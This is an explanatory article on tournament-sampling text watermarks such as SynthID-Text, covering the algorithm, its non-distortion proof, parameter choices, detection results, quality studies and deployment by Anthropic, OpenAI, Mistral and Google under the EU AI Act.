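# Text watermarking by tournament sampling, and why it can make a model's outputs look alike

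## How a language model picks words, and where a watermark fits in

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices that readers do not notice but software with the right secret number can find. Tournament sampling is one way to make such a pattern. Google DeepMind developed it for SynthID-Text, the watermark in the text of its Gemini models, and Anthropic has been building a version of it into Claude since August 2026. As a side effect, if a provider keeps reusing one secret number, answers that should be independent can agree more often than they otherwise would, and anyone comparing them may attribute the agreement to the model's preferences. Both the watermark and the side effect come from the random draw that picks each next word.

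### The random draw

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At every step the model takes in the text so far, prompt included, and computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. Raschka (2026) illustrates it with the words "The weather today is cold and", after which the candidates are "grey" with probability 0.50, "overcast" with 0.30, "gloomy" with 0.15 and "cloudy" with 0.05. (A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, nearly all of them with a probability close to zero at any given step.)

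The sampler, a piece of code that runs after the model has finished its computation, picks one of them. In the simplest case, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 gives "grey", 0.50 to 0.80 gives "overcast", 0.80 to 0.95 gives "gloomy", and anything higher gives "cloudy". The chosen word is added to the text, the model computes a new distribution, and the sampler draws again.

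Users of a model can often adjust the draw. The best-known control is temperature, a number T that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of "grey" rises from 0.50 to 0.68 and that of "cloudy" falls below 0.01. At T = 2, their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.12. As T approaches zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token, which tends to produce dull, repetitive prose. Two other controls, top_k and top_p, remove the least likely tokens before the draw. Top_k keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top_p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.

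A provider can replace the sampler without retraining the model, because doing so doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the probabilities. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* presents the watermark as an option in the text-generation software that works with any model without modification. Because the sampler is separate from the weights, it can also cause regularities in a model's answers on its own.

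Some steps leave the sampler much more choice than others, and entropy measures how much. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has one bit and a certainty has none. The weather prompt has 1.65 bits, so it leaves more choice than a coin toss. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" will do. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.99 and a single rival 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The sampler will then pick "Mathematica" for almost any random number it receives, so a watermark that acts through the sampler has almost no effect on the word chosen.

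### Random numbers from a key

An ordinary sampler gets its random numbers from a generator whose output nobody plans to reproduce, while a watermarking sampler gets them from a keyed pseudorandom function. This function combines a secret number, called the key, with another piece of data to produce a new number. The same key and data always give the same result, but the results look random to anyone without the key. In a text watermark, the other piece of data is the seeding context, which is the last few tokens of the text (four in the published version of SynthID-Text).

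The French company Mistral uses coin tosses to explain how a watermark can be detected in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, an account of its own watermark. Suppose you use a pseudorandom function and a secret number to generate a sequence of heads and tails. The sequence looks like fair tosses, but you can reproduce it because you know the number. The chance that 12 tosses of a fair coin would match your sequence exactly is 1 in 4,096. Each token of text gives weaker evidence than a coin toss because the model's probabilities also affect which token the sampler picks, but a page of prose contains many tokens.

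A reader of the blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* asked its author, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, how a detector can still work when the prompt is missing. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to explain quantum computing, then publish the answer without the prompt or the chatbot's opening lines. The prompt influenced every probability the model used to pick words, and nobody can reconstruct those probabilities from the published text.

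The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities because, as Aaronson explained, the watermark favours certain short sequences of tokens regardless of either. The pseudorandom values come from the key and the preceding tokens, which are in the published text. The detector feeds each group of four tokens and the key into the pseudorandom function to get the value for the token that follows. These values tend to be high in watermarked text, whereas in human text they are due to chance. The detector can't score the first few tokens of an excerpt because the tokens before them are missing.

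A drawback of this property is that the sampler uses the same pseudorandom values whenever the same four tokens appear under the same key, even in different conversations.

### From Aaronson's proposal to SynthID-Text

Aaronson devised his scheme in the autumn of 2022 while working at OpenAI, and as far as he knows it was the first watermark for language models. It uses Gumbel-max sampling. The pseudorandom function gives every candidate token a value u between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If the function gives "grey" 0.4, "overcast" 0.9, "gloomy" 0.2 and "cloudy" 0.7, then "grey" scores 0.4² = 0.16, "overcast" scores 0.9^3.33 = 0.70, and the other two score close to 0, so the sampler picks "overcast".

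The exponent 1/p preserves the model's probabilities. Picking the largest u^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(u)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at rate p. The chance that a given bus comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, and since the probabilities add up to 1, that chance is p. For detection, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) describes adding up −ln(1−u) over the text's tokens. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, whereas the "overcast" above contributes 2.3.

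Aaronson recalls that his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested the scheme, but that OpenAI's leaders declined to use it, mostly because they worried customers would leave for a competitor without a watermark. Aaronson never wrote the scheme up as a paper.

In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a different method, called the green-list method. The sampler uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount to the raw scores of the green tokens before it draws. A detector then counts green tokens. Adding 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "cloudy" are green, the probability of "overcast" rises from 0.30 to 0.69 and that of "grey" falls from 0.50 to 0.15. If the wrong rival to "Mathematica" is green and "Mathematica" is red, the chance of the error rises from 1% to 7%.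 *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) says that the method distorts the text, but that with well-chosen settings a strong mark reduces quality only slightly.

The green-list method shifts the probabilities, while Gumbel-max sampling leaves them alone and replaces only the source of randomness. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) use this difference to sort the published schemes into distortion-based and distortion-free. Much of the public argument about watermarks and writing quality comes from people who are thinking of a green list when they discuss a product that does not use one.

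The watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged only for a single response, averaged over all the keys a provider might have chosen. Xiang Li, who helped design OpenAI's watermark, gave an example in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the two words are still equally likely on average. But a provider that sticks to one key has changed the odds in that context. Gumbel-max sampling is the extreme case, because once the key, the context and the probabilities are fixed, it always picks the same word, which is "overcast" in the example above.

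Google DeepMind announced its text watermark in May 2024, in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*. Dathathri and colleagues described the method in *Nature* that October, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Tournament sampling draws several candidates from the next-token distribution and eliminates them in rounds by comparing their pseudorandom scores. The standard configuration replaces only the randomness, as Gumbel-max sampling does, while another configuration distorts the probabilities to strengthen the signal. Google was already using the method in Gemini when the paper came out, which to the developers' knowledge made it the first text watermark deployed at scale.

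### The EU marking duty

For almost two years, Google was nearly the only company using watermarks at large scale, but European law changed that. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the EU market had until 2 December, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Tools that only assist with editing and do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt, and common technical standards for the marks are still being prepared, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

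The Act doesn't require tournament sampling. Around 190 organisations, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, which accepts watermarking as one technique among others. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* introduced the company's own text watermark, textGrain. (OpenAI also uses SynthID, but for images and audio.) *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to switch textGrain on for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks, and that API customers anywhere can opt in. To reduce repetitive output, textGrain limits how much of the sampler's randomness the key can remove, so some remains even when the key is fixed. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee,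 2026) contrasts this with Gumbel-max sampling. Mistral followed on 2 December with a Gumbel-max watermark, also designed to reduce repetition, that picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

### What Anthropic has announced, and what it has not

Anthropic chose a version of SynthID-Text. In its post of 14 August the company explained that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, and that it applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Users cannot switch it off. In early December 2026 the company's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed 19 models with text watermarks:

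| Family | Listed without a caveat | Watermark may be unreliable at non-default temperature, top_p or top_k |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | 5.2, 5.1, 5 | |
| Mythos | 5.2, 5.1, 5 | |
| Opus | 5.5, 5, 4.8, 4.7 | 4.6, 4.5, 3 |
| Sonnet | 5.5, 5 | 4.6, 4.5 |
| Haiku | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The support page describes the watermark as working "at the model level", meaning that it appears in text from any Claude product. The phrase is easy to misread as a claim about the weights, but the caveat for the six older models is consistent with a watermark in the sampler, since temperature, top_p and top_k are all sampler settings.

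Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic knows which configuration of SynthID-Text it runs or at what strength. The statement about randomness suggests the configuration that leaves single responses undistorted, but outsiders cannot inspect it. It is also unclear whether the watermark has an entropy cutoff, a threshold below which it switches off. Anthropic writes that it does not apply the watermark where an exact output is required, as in much code. That could describe a cutoff, or it could just restate the "Mathematica" point that a keyed draw cannot change the outcome when the next word is already certain. The seeding context is "a few words", with no number given.

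The biggest unknown affecting how much separate answers agree is how many keys Anthropic uses and how often it changes them. The company has said that neither the watermark nor its key reveals anything about the user, but this doesn't establish whether all of Claude's traffic shares one key. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test can distinguish a shared key from a separate key for each customer.

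## Choosing a token by tournament, step by step

Anthropic keeps its settings private, but the algorithm behind them is public. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* gives it in full.

### The algorithm

The tournament comes after temperature, top_k and top_p, so it can only choose tokens that those controls have left in the distribution. For a tournament with m layers, the sampler produces each token as follows:

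1. It feeds the key and the last four tokens into a hash function, which scrambles them into a single number, the seed.
2. For every token and every layer, it hashes the token, the layer number and the seed together. The result is equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range. If it falls in the lower half, the token's g-value in that layer is 0, and otherwise it is 1.
3. It draws 2^m candidates from the next-token distribution. The draws are independent, so the same token can come up several times.
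4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher g-value in layer 1 advances. If the g-values are equal, the sampler picks one of the two at random.
5. It pairs the winners at random and compares their g-values in layer 2, then continues in the same way until layer m leaves one winner. It adds that token to the text.

The sampler then repeats the whole procedure for the next token, with a new seed because the last four tokens have changed.

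The first two steps give each token a list of m zeros and ones, and all copies of a token in the tournament share the same list.

Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* illustrates a three-layer tournament with the weather prompt. The g-values in layers one to three are (1, 0, 1) for "grey", (0, 1, 0) for "overcast", (0, 0, 1) for "gloomy" and (1, 0, 0) for "cloudy". Three layers need 2³ = 8 candidates, and "grey" happens to be four of them.

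| Layer | Match | g-values | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloudy v. grey | 1, 1 | cloudy (random) |
| 1 | overcast v. grey | 0, 1 | grey |
| 1 | gloomy v. overcast | 0, 0 | overcast (random) |
| 1 | grey v. grey | 1, 1 | grey |
| 2 | cloudy v. grey | 0, 0 | grey (random) |
| 2 | overcast v. grey | 1, 0 | overcast |
| 3 | grey v. overcast | 1, 0 | grey |

The sampler writes "grey". If it reran the tournament with the same key and preceding tokens, the g-values would be the same, but it would draw new candidates and break ties afresh, so another word could win.

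The tournament watermarks the text because winners tend to have high g-values. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026) lists four cases for a match between two different tokens: both have a g-value of 1, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The cases are equally likely, and in three of them (75% of the time) the winner has a g-value of 1. When both candidates are the same token, the match has no effect, and the winner has a g-value of 1 only half the time. In the weather example, two draws give the same word with probability 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, so the winner of a first-layer match has a g-value of 1 about 66% of the time.

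### A formula that replaces the tournament

The number of candidates doubles with each layer. Most of DeepMind's experiments used 30 layers, which would require the sampler to draw 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for every token. The sampler can avoid this by calculating each token's chance of winning the tournament and then drawing one token according to those chances. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), which compares several watermarks, calls this version vectorized tournament sampling.

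Let p(w) be the probability of token w before a layer, g(w) its g-value in that layer, and r the total probability of all the tokens whose g-value is 1. The layer changes the probability of w to

p(w) × (1 + g(w) − r).

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in this form. You can derive it from a single match. Token w can win as the first draw or as the second, and by symmetry both are equally likely. To win as the first, w must be drawn first, which has probability p(w), and then advance against whichever token is drawn second.

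Suppose g(w) = 1. If the opponent's g-value is 0, which has probability 1 − r, w always wins. If the opponent's g-value is 1, which has probability r, w wins half the time. Since w can be drawn in either of the two places, each with probability p(w), its total probability of winning is 2p(w) × (1 − r + r/2) = p(w) × (2 − r).

Now suppose g(w) = 0. Then w can win only against another token with a 0, and it wins half of those matches, so its chance is 2p(w) × (1 − r)/2 = p(w) × (1 − r). The formula combines the two results. It also covers a match between two copies of w, where w wins whichever copy the random tie-break picks.

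*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) derives a more general formula for matches with any number of competitors and extends it to several layers by induction. With two competitors per match, an m-layer tournament is two separate (m − 1)-layer tournaments followed by a final. The finalists come from different sets of candidates, so once the g-values are fixed, they are independent draws from the distribution that the earlier layers produced, just as the original candidates are independent draws from the model's distribution. The same formula then gives the probability of each token winning the final. The sampler can therefore start with the model's probabilities, apply the formula once per layer, and draw one token from the resulting distribution with an ordinary random number.

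The tournament adds little computation compared with running the model. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* reports that Gemma 7B, one of Google's smaller models, took 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with a 30-layer tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel-max sampling added 0.26%.

### A worked example

Suppose the two most likely words in the weather prompt swap probabilities, so that "overcast" has 0.50 and "grey" has 0.30. Layer 1 gives a 1 to "grey" and "cloudy", as in Raschka's tournament, and layer 2 gives a 1 to "overcast" and "gloomy".

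| Token | Model's probability | g-value in layer 1 | After layer 1 | g-value in layer 2 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.50 | 0 | 0.325 | 1 | 0.513 |
| grey | 0.30 | 1 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.286 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0975 | 1 | 0.154 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0825 | 0 | 0.048 |

In layer 1, r = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The formula multiplies the probabilities of "grey" and "cloudy" by 1 + 1 − 0.35 = 1.65, and those of "overcast" and "gloomy" by 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. "Grey" rises from 0.30 to 0.495 and overtakes "overcast", which drops from 0.50 to 0.325. The four new probabilities still add up to 1.

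Layer 2 starts from these new probabilities, so r = 0.325 + 0.0975 = 0.4225. The multipliers are 1.5775 for "overcast" and "gloomy" and 0.5775 for the other two. "Overcast" is again the most likely word, at 0.513, and all four probabilities end up close to their original values.

They do so only because layer 2 gave a 1 to exactly the words that had a 0 in layer 1. Each word now has one 1 and one 0, so a detector that adds up g-values gets the same total whichever word the sampler picks, and this step provides no evidence of the watermark. If layer 2 had repeated the g-values of layer 1, "grey" would have risen to 0.704 and "overcast" would have fallen to 0.137. With Raschka's original probabilities and g-values, three layers raise "grey" from 0.50 to 0.82.

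### Tokens that are almost certain

The formula also shows how far one layer can move the probability p of a token w. It rises most, to 1 − (1 − p)², when w is the only token with a 1, because w then wins if at least one draw produces it. It falls most, to p², when w is the only token with a 0, because w then wins only if both draws produce it.

For an unlikely token, these limits are far apart in relative terms. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* gives "papaya" a 5% probability after the prompt "My favorite fruit is". One layer can reduce that to 0.25% or raise it to 9.75%.

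A probability of 0.99, such as that of "Mathematica" in the Newton example, can only shift to a value between 0.9801 and 0.9999. In 98% of matches both candidates are "Mathematica", so the g-values make no difference. This also keeps the watermark weak here, since the winner of a first-layer match has a g-value of 1 about 50.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Several layers could in principle add up to a large change. If "Mathematica" had a 0 and the only other candidate had a 1 in seven layers in a row, the probability of "Mathematica" would fall from 0.99 to 0.28. Such runs are rare, and the next result shows a limit on how often the other candidate can benefit.

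### Why the average stays the same

Tournament sampling with two competitors per match is non-distortionary, meaning changes like those in the worked example cancel out when averaged over all possible keys.

*Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* explains this by starting with a simpler procedure, which draws two tokens from the model's distribution and tosses a fair coin to decide which one to keep. If "mango" has a probability of 65%, each draw has a 0.65 chance of being "mango" and a 0.5 chance of being kept. The total chance of keeping "mango" is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.65, the same as with a single draw. A tournament match replaces the coin with g-values. Over all keys, each token is equally likely to win, so the g-values have the same average effect as the coin.

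The formula gives an exact proof. Take any assignment of g-values in a layer and flip every value, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. The total probability of the tokens with a 1 changes from r to 1 − r. Token w's multiplier was 1 + g(w) − r, and after the flip it is

1 + (1 − g(w)) − (1 − r) = 1 − g(w) + r.

The two multipliers add up to 2, so they average 1. Because the g-values are independent and fair, every assignment is as likely as its flipped version. The multiplier therefore averages 1 over all assignments, and the average probability of w is p(w).

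You can check this against layer 1 of the worked example. With the g-values flipped, "overcast" and "gloomy" have the 1s, r is 0.65, and the probability of "grey" is 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Without the flip it was 0.495. The average of the two is 0.30, the model's own probability. The 16 possible assignments of g-values to four tokens form eight such pairs, and each pair averages to the model's own probabilities.

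Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give an even shorter version. The average of g(w) is 1/2. The average of r is also 1/2, because r is a weighted average of g-values. So the average of 1 + g(w) − r is 1. (g(w) and r are not independent of each other, since r includes w's own share, but the average of a difference is always the difference of the averages.)

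For several layers, suppose you already know the g-values of layer 1, and therefore the probabilities after it. The g-values of layer 2 are fair and independent of those in layer 1, so the proof applies again with the new probabilities as the starting point. On average, layer 2 leaves them where layer 1 put them. Averaging over layer 1 as well brings you back to the model's probabilities. Written with p₀ for the model's distribution and pₘ for the distribution after layer m, the argument is

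E[pₘ(w)] = E[pₘ₋₁(w)] = … = E[p₁(w)] = p₀(w),

where E stands for the average over all g-values.

The proof requires each layer to have its own g-values and each match to have exactly two competitors. If the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a second layer reuses the first layer's g-values, the average probability of the likelier word drops from 0.9 to 0.864. If there is instead a single match with three candidates, the average drops to 0.882. The unlikely word gains because, when it alone has a 1, it wins if it appears even once among the candidates. DeepMind's distortionary configuration uses matches with more than two candidates.

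The result also shows that the g-values can make the wrong word likelier than "Mathematica" in at most 1 case in 50. The wrong word starts with a probability of 0.01, and its average probability over all keys must still be 0.01 after any number of layers. If its probability reached 0.5 or more in over 2% of cases, that average would exceed 0.01. Because the average doesn't change, the sampler writes the wrong word no more often over all keys than an ordinary sampler would.

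### From one token to a whole response

So far the proof covers a single token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. When factors are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. The watermark therefore leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the g-values at different steps are independent.

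The g-values are independent wherever the seeding contexts differ, because each context gives an unrelated seed. (Strictly, the hash function only has to produce values that no feasible computation can distinguish from random ones.) But if the same four tokens occur twice in a response, the sampler gets the same g-values both times.

Suppose the model has an even choice between the same two words at two steps. An ordinary sampler picks the same word both times 50% of the time. A one-layer tournament with shared g-values does so 56% of the time, even though each word still has a 50% chance at each step on its own. More layers make repetition more likely. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* cites earlier work in which repeated contexts caused text to get stuck in loops.

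Repeated context masking fixes this. The sampler keeps a list of the seeding contexts it has already used for the watermark. When one recurs, it samples normally from the model's distribution. Every watermarked step in the response then has its own independent seed, and every unmarked step uses the model's probabilities directly, so the average probability of the response is exactly the model's. In most of DeepMind's experiments, the list covers only the current response, so the guarantee does not extend to a context that recurs in another response.

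### How Gumbel-max sampling differs

Gumbel-max sampling is also non-distortionary for a single token. According to *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, it gives the winning token a probability of 1 and all the others 0. In the worked example, "overcast" would have a probability of 1 under half of the possible keys and 0 under the other half, which averages to 0.50. In the tournament, by contrast, its probability moves up or down by varying amounts.

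DeepMind's paper calls a sampler deterministic if the same probabilities and the same seed always produce the same token, and probabilistic otherwise. Gumbel-max sampling is deterministic, while tournament sampling is probabilistic because the key fixes the g-values but not the candidates or the tie-breaks. In the version that uses the formula, only the last draw is random. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing the tournament as a series of changes to the distribution followed by a random draw.

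Anthropic's explanation of Claude's watermark obscures this difference. It describes the key and a few preceding words as determining which word the model should pick, and compares the method to a game of Monopoly in which players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. That comparison fits Gumbel-max sampling well. A closer comparison for tournament sampling would be a game in which players still roll a die, but use the digits of pi to load it differently before each roll.

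According to *MirrorMark* (2026), the remaining randomness gives tournament sampling more varied output than Gumbel-max sampling for the same prompt and key. Adding layers tends to reduce this variety, because each layer concentrates the probability on fewer tokens. Unless one token is already certain, a layer with two competitors per match increases, on average, the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Feng and colleagues restate this theorem from the supplement to DeepMind's paper.

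For fair zeros and ones, the theorem gives the size of the increase. If S₂ is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance of a match between two draws, and S₃ is the sum of the cubed probabilities, then the average chance of a match after one layer is

1.25 S₂ + 0.25 S₂² − 0.5 S₃.

In the worked example, S₂ is 0.365 and S₃ is 0.1555, so the average after one layer is 0.412.

The effect becomes large over many layers. When two words are equally likely, two ordinary draws differ 50% of the time. After one layer with the same g-values for both draws, they differ 44% of the time on average. Repeating the calculation for 30 layers gives an upper limit of about 10%. With Gumbel-max sampling, the two draws never differ. A 30-layer tournament is therefore still probabilistic, but for a choice like this it behaves much more like Gumbel-max sampling than ordinary sampling.

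## Choosing the settings, and what they do to text quality

An operator using tournament sampling has to choose the number of layers, the length of the seeding context, the distribution of the g-values, the number of candidates per match, and how long the sampler remembers the contexts it has used. In most of the experiments in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, DeepMind used 30 layers, a four-token seeding context, g-values of 0 or 1 with equal probability, two candidates per match, and a memory that lasts for one response.

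### The number of layers

More layers give a detector more to read. With 30 layers, a 200-token response contains almost 6,000 g-values, but those from the later layers are worth less. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, give the chance that the chosen token has a g-value of 1 in a particular layer as

3/4 − S₂/4,

where S₂ is again the chance that two draws from the distribution entering that layer produce the same token. In unmarked text the chance is 1/2, so the layer's signal is the difference, (1 − S₂)/4. Each layer raises S₂ on average, which leaves less signal for the next. If the model has an even choice between two words, the chosen word has a 1 in the first layer 62.5% of the time, in the second 60.9%, and in the thirtieth at most 52.6%.

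Late layers can even make detection worse. In *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) proved that when a detector averages all the g-values in a text, its detection rate first rises and then falls as the operator adds layers. Once the early layers have nearly settled on a token, the remaining g-values carry almost no signal and dilute the average. If ten layers carry a signal and the operator adds ten that carry none, the average's excess over 1/2 halves, but its random variation shrinks only by a factor of √2, so the signal is 29% weaker relative to the noise. A Bayesian detector avoids this problem by learning from sample texts how informative each layer's g-values are. Its detection rate never falls as layers are added, though it eventually levels off.

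Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with a detector that weights all layers equally. They tested it on texts of 250 tokens at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which means it wrongly flags one unwatermarked text in 10,000. For Mistral 7B, it detected 85.5% of watermarked texts with 25 layers and 83.2% with 30. For Llama 3.2 3B, it detected 88.2% with 20 layers, 88.6% with 25 and 88.4% with 30. An operator using the Llama model could therefore drop the last ten of 30 layers with almost no loss of detection, and the sampler would keep more of its randomness.

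Their main proposal is to keep the 30 layers and weaken each one. The sampler mixes the distribution that comes out of a layer with the one that went in. If the output has a share λ in the mixture, the formula for a layer becomes

p(w) × (1 + λ(g(w) − r)).

With λ = 0.8, the first layer of the earlier worked example raises "grey" from 0.30 to 0.456 instead of 0.495. The watermark is still non-distortionary, because both parts of the mixture average out to the model's probabilities. The first layer gives a weaker signal, but it uses up less entropy and so leaves more for the later layers.

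On 150-token texts, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, this change raised the detection rate from 75.1% to 79.7% for Llama and from 73.1% to 78.8% for Mistral. The gains were smaller at 250 tokens, where detection was already above 90%. Chen and colleagues tested only small models, and a Bayesian detector might gain less because it already gives the weak layers less weight. The result is still useful because improving detection usually reduces variety, and this change somewhat improves both. For example, when two words are equally likely, two draws with the same g-values differ 46% of the time after one weakened layer and 44% after a full one.

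### The seeding context and the sampler's memory

A short seeding context makes the watermark more resistant to editing. With four tokens of context, changing one token spoils the g-values at five positions, its own and the next four. If someone replaces a random 10% of the tokens, 59% of positions keep their original g-values, compared with 81% when the context is one token.

The drawback of a short context is that it recurs more often. With a single token, the sampler would use the same g-values after every "the", and would favour the same words there in everything it wrote. With four, this happens only after a repeated four-token phrase, such as "on the other hand". DeepMind's choice of four is a compromise. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) used two tokens for all the watermarks they compared in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*. A longer context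 doesn't help when two answers to the same prompt start with the same words, because their contexts match however many tokens the sampler uses.

Repeated context masking switches the watermark off when a context recurs within a response, which weakens the signal somewhat. A very repetitive response, such as a long table or boilerplate code, has many unmarked positions, so its watermark is harder to detect. The sampler could also store contexts from earlier responses and switch the watermark off when they recur, which would preserve variety between responses but leave even more text unmarked.

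### Zeros and ones, or fractions

A match between two different tokens carries a signal only if their g-values differ. If a share q of all g-values are 1, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 0.5 and only 18% when q is 0.1. Omidi and colleagues proved that 0.5 is the best choice for detection.

DeepMind also tried g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ties then practically never occur, so the key decides every match between different tokens. By the formulas in Omidi and colleagues' analysis, the first layer's signal is about 15% stronger relative to the noise than with zeros and ones. But the randomness in the choice of token runs out faster. After one layer, two draws from a choice between two equally likely tokens differ 37.5% of the time, compared with 44% for zeros and ones. With 30 layers, that is a reason to prefer zeros and ones despite their weaker signal,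 and DeepMind mostly used them.

### More than two candidates per match

Adding candidates strengthens the watermark. When three different tokens compete, the winner has a g-value of 1 unless all three have a 0. This means that 87.5% of winners have a g-value of 1, compared with 75% when two different tokens compete. Using more than two candidates is the distortionary setting, which favours unlikely tokens.

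In the Newton example, the average probability of the wrong word stays at 1% with two candidates per match, but with three it rises to 1.24% after one layer and 1.53% after two.

An operator might accept this damage if detection mattered most. DeepMind compared its distortionary setting with the green-list method on 200-token texts. It measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. For the same effect on perplexity, tournament sampling had substantially higher detection rates. Google nonetheless used the non-distortionary setting in Gemini.

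### Speed

Speed hardly constrains the choice of settings. DeepMind measured a delay of under 1% on Gemma 7B, and the percentage would be smaller on a larger model because the tournament takes the same amount of time. Anthropic likewise describes the effect on Claude's speed as negligible, and the watermark adds no billed tokens.

Speculative sampling, which many providers use to generate text faster, complicates watermarking. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. DeepMind offers one way to add the watermark that preserves its strength but may slow generation, and another that preserves the speed but may weaken the watermark. In a test of the faster method, a 2-billion-parameter model drafted three tokens at a time for a 7-billion-parameter model, which accepted about as many of them as it did without a watermark.

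### The evidence on quality

In the largest test, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

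Random routing makes this a fair comparison, but it involved far fewer than 20 million judgements, because both rates count only the responses that users rated, and most chatbot users never rate any. If users had rated 1% of responses, each side would have had about 100,000 ratings, enough to reliably detect a shift of roughly 0.6 percentage points in the share of thumbs-up. So the test could have detected a modest drop in satisfaction, provided it was the kind of drop that leads people to rate responses.

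DeepMind also ran a smaller study in which raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. Gemma 7B generated the answers to 3,000 questions that call for an explanation of several sentences. Raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. A direct comparison is more sensitive than a thumbs-up button. With one rating per question and no ties, 3,000 pairs would usually be enough to detect a preference of 53 to 47, though ties reduce that sensitivity.

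Automated measures are cheaper but cruder. DeepMind found that watermarking made no significant difference to perplexity or benchmark scores. Fernandez and colleagues had language models rewrite existing text with a watermark, then compared methods by the watermark's strength and the text's naturalness, as scored by another model. On passages from Dickens, Gumbel-max sampling did better than SynthID-Text with 10, 20 or 30 layers. DeepMind, by contrast, found tournament sampling easier to detect than Gumbel-max sampling at the same text length, especially when entropy was low. The two studies differ in task, context length and detector, so they don't settle which method is better in general. Fernandez and colleagues also caution that automated scores can't fully capture how people perceive a text.

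Anthropic's own evidence is thinner. The company reports that internal testing showed no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures.

In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* (2026), Sean Goedecke tested whether readers could spot a watermark with an online quiz. For each of ten questions, he used the open model Qwen3-30B to write three answers, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text, and asked readers to pick out the watermarked one. Guessing gives an average score of 3.33. The first 278 participants averaged 3.92, but suspiciously many scored exactly 6. The watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose A scored 6. After he reshuffled the answers, 73 new participants averaged 3.4.

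The quiz later reached about 4,700 responses, with an average score of 3.44. That is only slightly above the 3.33 expected by chance, but with so many responses the difference is too large to be luck. Goedecke suspects that some people still chose A every time, which now gave a score of 4. This fits the numbers, since about 16% of participants would have to do this to produce the excess, and the surplus of 6s in the first round suggests that about 13% did. Readers therefore showed little or no ability to spot the watermark in these ten answers. The quiz is weaker evidence about quality than the side-by-side ratings because it didn't ask which answer was best and used only one small set of texts.

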